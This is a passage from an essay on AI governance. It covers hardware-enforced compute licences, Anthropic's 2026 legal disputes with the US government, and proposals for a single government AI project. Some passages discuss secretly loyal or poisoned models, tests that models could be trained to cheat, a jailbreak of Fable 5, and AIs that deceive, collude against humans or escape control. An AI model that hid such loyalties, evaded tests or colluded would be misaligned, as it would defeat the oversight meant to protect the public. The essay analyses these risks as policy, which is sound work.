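Some researchers want to build the power to refuse into the chips themselves, which would also work on a company that owns its data centres. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe a design that would work as follows:

1. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out.
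2. The second processor can certify facts about the chip's work, such as that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else about it.
3. It can also enforce rules. It might refuse to continue a large run without an unexpired licence, or without the approval of several parties.
4. It has to install a software update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or it blocks the chip.
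5. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

With an expiring licence, a regulator who is unsure can stop a company by doing nothing, whereas regulators usually have to act. That is a remedy for the timidity of the Swiss banking supervisor, but it also makes it easy to harass a company, since an official doesn't have to give written reasons for doing nothing.

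Petrie and colleagues wrote mainly about rival states that want to check each other's promises. They would let the parties choose anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" to set the rules. Rules set by the owner would not restrain the owner's chief executive. Guarding against abuse by a developer would require giving most of the keys to people the developer can't dismiss, such as judges, regulators in different countries or an auditor with a fixed term.

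The same hardware could make access to a model less exclusive. A developer could put a model on chips that belong to someone else, such as an allied government, and lock it so that the recipient could use it but not copy or alter it. The developer could not then withdraw this access, even in a crisis. Petrie and colleagues suggest this as a way for a leading state to reassure its rivals, but a legislature could ask a dominant company for the same reassurance.

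The chip can count operations and require a test during training, but it can't determine what the training is for. Petrie and colleagues write that tests a developer can't train a model to cheat are "a very difficult open problem". The chip might be unable to distinguish a run that produced a secretly loyal model from any other run of the same size.

The technology is also unfinished. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected the first versions to compromise on security and support only simple rules. Nvidia's existing security features, which encrypt data while a chip works on it, did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, though the company had suggested that its next generation would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes chip-enforced licences and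 limits on computation in its plan for a worldwide "pause button", but describes some of the mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, as not yet ready to use. The chips now in data centres have no such enclosures, so even a finished design would take years to spread unless somebody refitted the existing chips.

### How many keys, and who holds them

Suppose five keyholders vote on each large training run, which needs a set number of approvals to proceed. Each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve an abuse. Each honest keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly refusing a legitimate request. These figures are invented to illustrate how the number of approvals required matters.

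If each keyholder independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, a single keyholder would let an abuse through 10 per cent of the time. If any three of five keyholders can approve a run, an abuse needs at least three corrupt holders. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 per cent, and the chance of four or five adds 0.05 percentage points, making 0.86 per cent in total. If all five must approve, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

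Stricter rules block more legitimate runs. If five honest holders each independently approve a legitimate run with probability 0.9, all five approve it 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so a rule requiring unanimous approval blocks 41 per cent of legitimate runs. The three-of-five rule blocks a legitimate run only when at least three holders wrongly refuse it, which happens 0.86 per cent of the time.

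These figures assume that the holders go wrong independently. The last column below adds a 5 per cent chance that something corrupts all of them together.

| Approval needed from | Abuse gets through | Legitimate request blocked | Abuse gets through if there is also a 5% chance that all are corrupt together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One holder | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Any three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
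| Any four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

The three-of-five rule is more than ten times better than a single holder on both counts, as long as the holders are independent. The shared risk removes most of that protection, and requiring more signatures hardly helps. Requiring five instead of three reduces the danger only from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent and blocks two legitimate runs in five. Reducing the shared risk from 5 per cent to 1 would lower the danger under the three-of-five rule to 1.8 per cent without blocking any more legitimate runs.

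The number of keyholders matters less than what they have in common. If one president appoints all five, one bad president can corrupt them. If they all sign with the same software, one flaw may let a thief sign for everybody. OpenAI's four directors in 2023 had different jobs, but they all faced the same threat at once, the loss of nearly all the staff.

Honest key holders can also approve an abuse if they all rely on one auditor and that auditor misses it, so some of them need their own auditors and their own access to the model.

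A corrupt key holder can also do harm by refusing to sign. If all five must sign, any one of them can demand a favour in return. A company that keeps losing legitimate runs to such demands will have a good argument for abolishing the scheme.

### Training spread over many sites

Frontier data centres are hard to hide, but a developer might be able to train a model without one. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, found that a well-funded developer could evade rules that apply only to large computing sites by spreading its training over many small ones, though the cost rises steeply for the largest models. Rahman recommends stricter registration rules for sites, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

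This is a bigger problem for a register of data centres than for licences inside chips, because the lock stays with the chip wherever it goes. The danger for a licensing scheme comes from older chips without locks, which a developer could collect and use together. A dominant developer would find this harder than a little-known one, since investors, suppliers and employees could notice a large purchase that never reached its known sites, but the scheme would still need people to look for missing chips.

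### Who writes the rules for the chips

If every advanced chip stops working unless it installs an approved update, whoever approves the updates has power over everyone who uses AI. They could block a competitor's training run, switch off another country's data centres or exempt their own from the requirement. An executive who wanted to seize power might find it easier to take over the one body that approves updates than to outgrow every rival.

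Petrie and colleagues include some safeguards in their design. It would be open source, so that anyone could inspect it. The part that can destroy a chip would be separate from the part that receives updates, so that nobody could destroy a chip remotely. They also suggest a category of "irrevocably allowed workloads", which later rules could not forbid.

Open code would help outsiders recognise a bad update, but an owner who refused to install it would still lose the use of the chip when the deadline passed. A longer deadline would give courts and governments time to respond, but it would also slow the reaction when the danger comes from a developer.

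Dividing control of the rules among several keyholders makes capture harder, but someone still has to choose the keyholders, and Hobbes would call that person the real sovereign. A partial answer is to make the rules harder to change than to apply. Ordinary licences could need three of five signatures, while changes to the rules or the list of keyholders could need four. On the figures above, a four-of-five requirement blocks 8 per cent of legitimate requests, which would be a nuisance for everyday licences but tolerable for changes made once every few years.

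The keyholders' agreement would also depend on the chipmakers. A few American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a government with authority over them could order them to add a backdoor that bypasses the shared keys. Petrie and colleagues want the supply chain for the enclosures and their processors to satisfy every party that relies on them. If several states held keys, that could mean letting foreign inspectors into the factories.

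## The US government's disputes with Anthropic: the state as a check and as a danger

A government that can give orders to chipmakers can also give orders to AI developers. In 2026 the US government used national security laws against Anthropic twice. In February it tried to drive the company out of government and defence work because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for two purposes. In June it forced the company to withdraw its newest models from customers worldwide.

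### The two uses Anthropic refused to allow

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed.

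Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, a warning Anthropic is well placed to give as Claude's developer. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. This is a political judgement, and the government could fairly reply that Congress should make it.

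On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

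At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's order, read literally, was the more dangerous of the two. It would have forced Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with compute and also work for the US military, to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this part of the order. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

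Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive one publicly, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

### A supplier that can change its model

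Michael also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designations. He argued that the Pentagon can't see inside an AI model and therefore depends on its supplier's good faith. Anthropic had insisted on limits beyond those in the law and had criticised the Pentagon in the press. He argued that if Anthropic thought the military had broken one of those limits, it might disable Claude or change the model's behaviour during an operation.

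The government could point to some incidents. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions, which a commander under attack could hardly do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

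Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. The objection is a serious one for anyone worried about dominant developers, because Amodei is unelected and a chief executive who could veto military operations would have the kind of power that checks on developers are meant to prevent.

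But the memorandum's main claim was wrong, because Anthropic can't read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government's lawyers stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version before delivering it.

That danger is real and closely resembles Forethought's scenario of an army running on secretly loyal software. Lin replied that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. Her ruling was sound on the evidence before her, but the auditing games suggest that such tests could easily miss a hidden loyalty.

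But the government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings it can't inspect. Any supplier could poison an update, so excluding Anthropic does little to reduce that risk. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Punishing a supplier for objecting openly teaches the others to hide their objections. The Pentagon would be safer if it inspected every supplier's training data and bought from several suppliers.

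### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
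| Reach | The Pentagon's national security systems | The Pentagon's technology purchases more broadly, and possibly other agencies after a joint review |
| Warning to the company | The law requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, except in an emergency |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

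Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. According to PBS, the administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its own contracts. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military purchases during a war.

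In August Lin made her ruling final, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond. In his announcement, Hegseth had complained about the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had also judged whether it was dangerous. He produced the justification one business day after Hegseth's announcement, although the Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

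A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the decision depended on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product, even without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the other law, which requires an adversary.

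The courts disagreed about the government's conduct. The majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. It also excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedure set by law, on the grounds that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning favours officials who have made up their minds in advance. Lin took the opposite view of the procedural failures in her case, noting that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake at the centre of Michael's memorandum if anyone had shown it to the company.

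One of Forethought's safeguards against a coup is to train models to refuse to help with one. Under the majority's reading of "manipulate", the Pentagon could now treat such training as a supply-chain risk if it blocked a task that officials considered authorised, even if the developer had openly described it. Officials would still have to find that excluding the product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would do, but courts may defer to them on both points.

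Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). That is an advocate's description, but nearly every software company does decide what its product will refuse to do. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling remains in force unless the court agrees to reconsider it.

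### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The second dispute began at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, when Anthropic received a government directive about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which limit sending sensitive technology abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the directive barred all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer that night.

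The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials appeared to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, officials offered only spoken evidence, and the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, but the government has not published its own account.

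The company had few ways to contest the order. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's main export-control law, exempts decisions made under it from the rules that let courts overturn arbitrary agency action. Lin relied on those rules, among others, when she struck down Hegseth's designation. If the order rested on the 2018 act, as seems likely, Anthropic could still have argued that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the constitution, but those claims are harder to win. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would at least come with written reasons, a hearing and, after 45 days, review by a judge.

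Anthropic complied and negotiated. On 26 June the government let the company give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June lifted the controls altogether, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases, including those of future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these promises in a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The reported terms include no specific change to either model.

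The promise about future models may have the most lasting effect. Executive Order 14409 still rules out mandatory licensing, but a company that has just lost its best products for 18 days will probably ask the government before releasing the next ones. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. A company that complies with a request has no order to challenge in court. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

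His complaint is relevant to exclusive access. The directive apparently left Anthropic's American staff free to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the public could not. The partial release then gave government-approved organisations access to one of them. An order meant to protect the public can therefore leave the strongest models with a developer and the organisations its government favours, which is the situation Forethought warns about.

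Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's later draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

Anthropic did poorly as a check on the Pentagon when judged by the five questions from the opening section. It could not see how the military used Claude, so it would probably learn of a violation only from a whistleblower or the press. Lin described the terms of use as a purely contractual limit that the company had no technical means to enforce. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next model, but the old one would keep running.

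Training is a stronger limit than a contract because it is part of the model. A model trained to refuse mass surveillance would refuse it on a classified network too, at least until someone found a way around the training. But the D.C. Circuit majority treated this kind of training as manipulation.

Anthropic was also easy to replace. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were mostly theatre. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, but the Pentagon needs only one willing company. As in Weingast's game, each supplier gains by not resisting when the government targets another. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract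 for AI services, so a new supplier that wanted limits would have to contest the clause before signing.

Anthropic's refusal still did some good, because the company explained it publicly and people now know what the Pentagon asked for. Legislators can decide whether to forbid it. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. It would also remove the objection that an unelected executive was making the rules.

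### How the courts did

Courts can't go looking for abuses, but in this case they made the government show its reasons. The record it produced was thin. A few pages by Michael contained the whole justification, and a friendly email that Anthropic supplied contradicted them. Judge Lin could also undo Hegseth's actions, and neither he nor Anthropic could dismiss her. Trump nominated the two judges in the D.C. Circuit majority, but he can't dismiss them either.

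Slowness was a bigger weakness. Lin issued her first order 17 days after the lawsuit was filed, which is quick for a court, but her final ruling took almost six months. The June suspension lasted 18 days, so even if Anthropic had sued at once and found an equally fast judge, an order would have ended the suspension only one day sooner.

Judges also hesitate to overrule the government about military technology they don't understand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. She and Katsas suggested that this unpredictability, together with the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, might be enough to justify the designation. If so, the government can exclude almost any AI developer it has stopped trusting, because all developers' models are black boxes.

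### A government that can stop a developer

The state can still easily stop a leading AI developer, as the US government did with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's post, and the June directive took two models away from hundreds of millions of people in one evening. None of the voluntary auditors now working with AI companies can do anything like this.

However, both episodes tested that power on a company that obeyed the law. Anthropic switched off its own models, but a chief executive in the middle of a coup might refuse to. Officials would then have to find the right data centres and cut off their electricity, perhaps while the executive's AI was working against them. The directive also did not restrict American staff inside the company, where a plot would most likely start.

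The government was much worse at detecting problems than at stopping them. It made its first case against Anthropic without establishing whether the company could access its models after delivery. In June it withdrew two products because of a technique that, if Anthropic is right, revealed nothing new. A regulator with its own experts and an obligation to hear the company first might have avoided both mistakes.

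Anthropic could not dismiss the government, but the government wanted its technology. In April, while the Pentagon's designation was in force, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using an earlier version of Mythos, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. When a government depends on a developer's technology, the developer has some protection against unfair treatment, but it would be equally protected if it were guilty.

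Neither dispute concerned abuse of power by Anthropic's leaders. In February the government punished the company for withholding its help, and in June it worried about what outsiders might do with a model. The government has not yet used these powers against a chief executive who was misusing AI. A president who wanted to spy on opponents could use them against a developer that refused to help and spare one that agreed.

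## Proposals for a single AI project under government control

Some people want the government to go further and take charge of frontier AI itself. In a single project, one organisation, usually run by a government, would develop all the most capable models, so no private company would have them to abuse. Supporters tend to make three claims together, though each could be true without the others: that a single project would end the race between developers, that it would be easier to protect from theft, and that it would answer to voters.

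### The general argument for one authority

The most general case comes from Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he specifies that this agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, and the agency could leave its citizens free to pursue their own goals. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve.

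He gave a more urgent reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, anybody could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

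Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably settles the most dangerous disputes between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

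Bostrom imagines a drastic remedy for dangerous individuals, in which a state makes everyone wear a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time. To restrain states, he imagines a global institution strong enough to forbid them all from using the technology. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on these remedies. He concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

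If advanced AI is what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, each additional developer is another chance for disaster. But his argument supports a power to stop dangerous activity, which is different from a monopoly on building the technology. His example of a moderate precaution is to let a small number of closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everybody else. Someone who accepts his argument could want the same for AI, with several developers and one strict regulator. Supporters of a single project also have to show that governments can't control these companies without running them.

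### A Leviathan made of many AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects competition to favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power. As a defence, he proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs with different goals, together with humans who consent to the group representing them, that would unite against any member trying to dominate. Despite its name, the group would work differently from Hobbes's sovereign. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans banded together against would-be tyrants, helped by weapons that let the weak kill the strong.

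Hendrycks's Leviathan is closer to Weingast's two groups resisting a ruler than to a government monopoly. Hendrycks says that it works only while no one agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and he admits that power is often distributed very unequally. A single project could easily become that agent. He also concedes that the AIs might collude against humans, and that a Leviathan replaces the risk from a single agent with the risk that the whole system fails. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI, so his Leviathan is a poor argument for putting everything under one organisation.

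### From a forecast to calls for nationalisation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that one would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with cloud providers and the state, without necessarily being seized, and he compared the arrangement to Boeing and Lockheed Martin's work for the Pentagon. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over. At the end of 2026, the leading developers are still separate, competing companies, though his forecast could still come true.

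Aschenbrenner thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligent AI could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. He points out that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own.

Calls for public ownership grew louder in 2026, though their supporters want very different things:

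- Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the biggest AI companies. David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill but acknowledged that the idea appeals even to some conservatives, Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. Trump said that on economics he and Sanders "aren't that far apart", a remark quoted in Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026).
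- Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, makes the case from the left for seizing the companies without compensation. He would use the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.
- The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argue from the centre for treating parts of the industry like nuclear weapons and central banks. They worry that a few companies will convert economic power into political power, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, which replies to them.
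- Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would wait to see whether the two companies fail financially. (This Sanders is Nathan, not the senator.) They would then turn the companies into public laboratories under congressional oversight.

Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, warned other executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize". One difficulty with using Ackerman's method to prevent abuse of power is that the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so the public would depend on the president to use the companies well.

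### Whether one project ends the race

A single American project would end most of the racing between American developers. This would be a benefit because a company that fears losing to a rival may skip safety work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that the benefit may be modest. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can.) Teams inside one organisation can also race each other, and regulation can slow a race between companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

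A single project's effect on the race between the United States and China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down when AI becomes most dangerous. But Forethought notes that China might respond by pooling its own compute, trying harder to steal models or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause it.

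A rival state might sabotage a national AI project as well as speed up its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to missile strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it could be stable if states signal clearly what would provoke an attack and build their data centres far from cities. If they are right, announcing a national project to win the AI race could provoke the conflict that the project was meant to prevent.

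A singleton ends arms races because nobody outside it is strong enough to compete. A national project ends the race only among the developers it absorbs, so Bostrom's argument that a singleton would solve coordination problems only partly supports such a project. The threat of foreign sabotage would restrain the project to some extent, but foreign governments have little reason to attack an American data centre to stop a president from abusing power over American voters.

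### Whether one project is easier to secure

The case for centralising is stronger on security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that no AI company then met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but keeping out a hostile state takes more. Aschenbrenner thinks only a government can protect models from full-scale Chinese espionage.

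A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to break into and could draw on the intelligence agencies. But Forethought points out that it would be a more tempting target, so serious attacks might come sooner, and that a very large project could have more buildings and staff to protect than several small ones. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it. Forethought sees no reason in principle why this couldn't work, but says it is not an expert on the subject. If a central project were the only way to keep models from terrorists, that would be a good reason to have one.

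The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows why security and oversight can be difficult to combine. Its secrecy worked better against the people who might have overseen it than against its main rival, the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that neither Congress as a body nor the vice president knew about the project. Soviet spies learned of it, and Bostrom writes that they helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb, although it would have managed without them a year or two later.

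Aschenbrenner expects AI researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and less freedom to leave. These measures would hinder spies, but they would also make it harder for an engineer who finds a secret loyalty in an AI system to report it. In a classified project, the engineer could go to prison for talking to a reporter.

### Whether voters could control it

Aschenbrenner argues for public control on the grounds that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". The events at OpenAI in 2023 support his claim about the companies. Voters can also remove a president but not a company's chief executive.

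But several of these institutions depend on people who can refuse orders, and obedient AI could replace those people whether a company or the government built it. So Aschenbrenner can't assume that a given check will still work once the AI that makes the project necessary has been built.

Elections are also slow, and voters can't punish what they don't know about. A president with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to find weaknesses in the constitution. In its report on coups, Forethought judges the risk to be significantly higher when only one project is developing frontier AI, but still serious when there are several.

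A monopoly makes a secret loyalty harder to find because fewer people outside the project have the skill and motive to expose it. It also makes exclusive access easier to keep because no competitor pressures the project to sell its best model. Forethought argues that a single project would also work more closely with the government than any of several companies could, since the president has limited time for each. At present the government can stop a developer, and a developer can at least publicly refuse to help the government, but both checks would disappear if the two became one organisation.

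Adam Thierer raises a different objection in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that officials would decide which companies and technologies deserve support, which would harm competition, innovation and free speech. He also rejects partial ownership and prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His point about innovation is a weak reply to people who think AI is developing dangerously fast. The concern about speech is more relevant here, because a government that runs the models people consult about politics could change the models' answers, as xAI did with Grok.

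Voters would have more formal authority over a government project than over a private company, but they might know less about it. Their ability to use that authority would depend on whether other bodies could see what the project was doing.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, either through abuse by their leaders or through misuse by somebody else. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. Replacing them with a single project reduces the risk only if that project's own annual chance is below 4.9 per cent.

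This is a generous allowance, nearly ten times the risk from each developer. Over eight years, the length of two presidential terms, a yearly risk of 4.9 per cent adds up to about 33 per cent. A single project could thus be very dangerous and still look better than the alternative. But the break-even point moves a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Yearly risk below which one holder is safer |
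| --- | --- |
| Ten developers at 0.5% each | 4.9% |
| Racing doubles each developer's risk to 1% | 9.6% |
| Regulation halves each developer's risk to 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Only three developers, at 0.5% each | 1.5% |
| Ten developers at 0.5%, but a catastrophe under one holder does five times as much harm | 1.0% |

The second and third rows show why an ideal government project should be compared with well-regulated companies. Comparing it with today's companies sets the best version of one arrangement against a mediocre version of the other. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of assuming that Congress will regulate the companies well but run its own project badly.

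The most important omission from the simple sum is probably how much harm an abuse of power would do. If one of ten developers abuses its power, the other nine may have models good enough to help resist it. If the only project does, nobody else has such models. Bostrom makes a similar point about bad governments. A badly run state may lose people to emigration, fall behind its neighbours or copy a better system from abroad, but a bad singleton would have no other states to lose people to, fall behind or copy. Other countries would still exist alongside a national AI project, unless its lead became overwhelming. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI might grow into a de facto world government.

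The calculation also treats the ten risks as independent. If every developer used the same faulty safeguard, they would tend to fail together, and their combined risk could be much closer to 0.5 per cent than to 4.9 per cent. The US government also cannot nationalise Chinese companies. If two of the ten developers were Chinese, an American project would replace only eight, and its break-even point would fall to 3.9 per cent. Anyone who stole a copy of the project's model would become another holder.

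Nobody knows the real probabilities, especially for a kind of project that has never existed. Forethought doesn't calculate a break-even point. Its best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power. It puts the chance of disaster from AI that escapes human control below 10 per cent, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks that disaster is much more likely could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to avoid it.

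### Whether centralisation is inevitable

Aschenbrenner replies that a government project is coming anyway. If so, starting early would leave time to improve security and train officials. Bostrom likewise doubts that the world can safely wait for a clear warning before acting, because decades of fear during the Cold War led to only limited nuclear disarmament.

Forethought agrees that early preparation would be better if centralisation were certain, but doubts that it is certain. Rising costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If total revenue is more than twice the cost of developing a frontier model, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopoly. The government will certainly want a large role in AI, but it can get one through contracts, as it does with makers of fighter jets.

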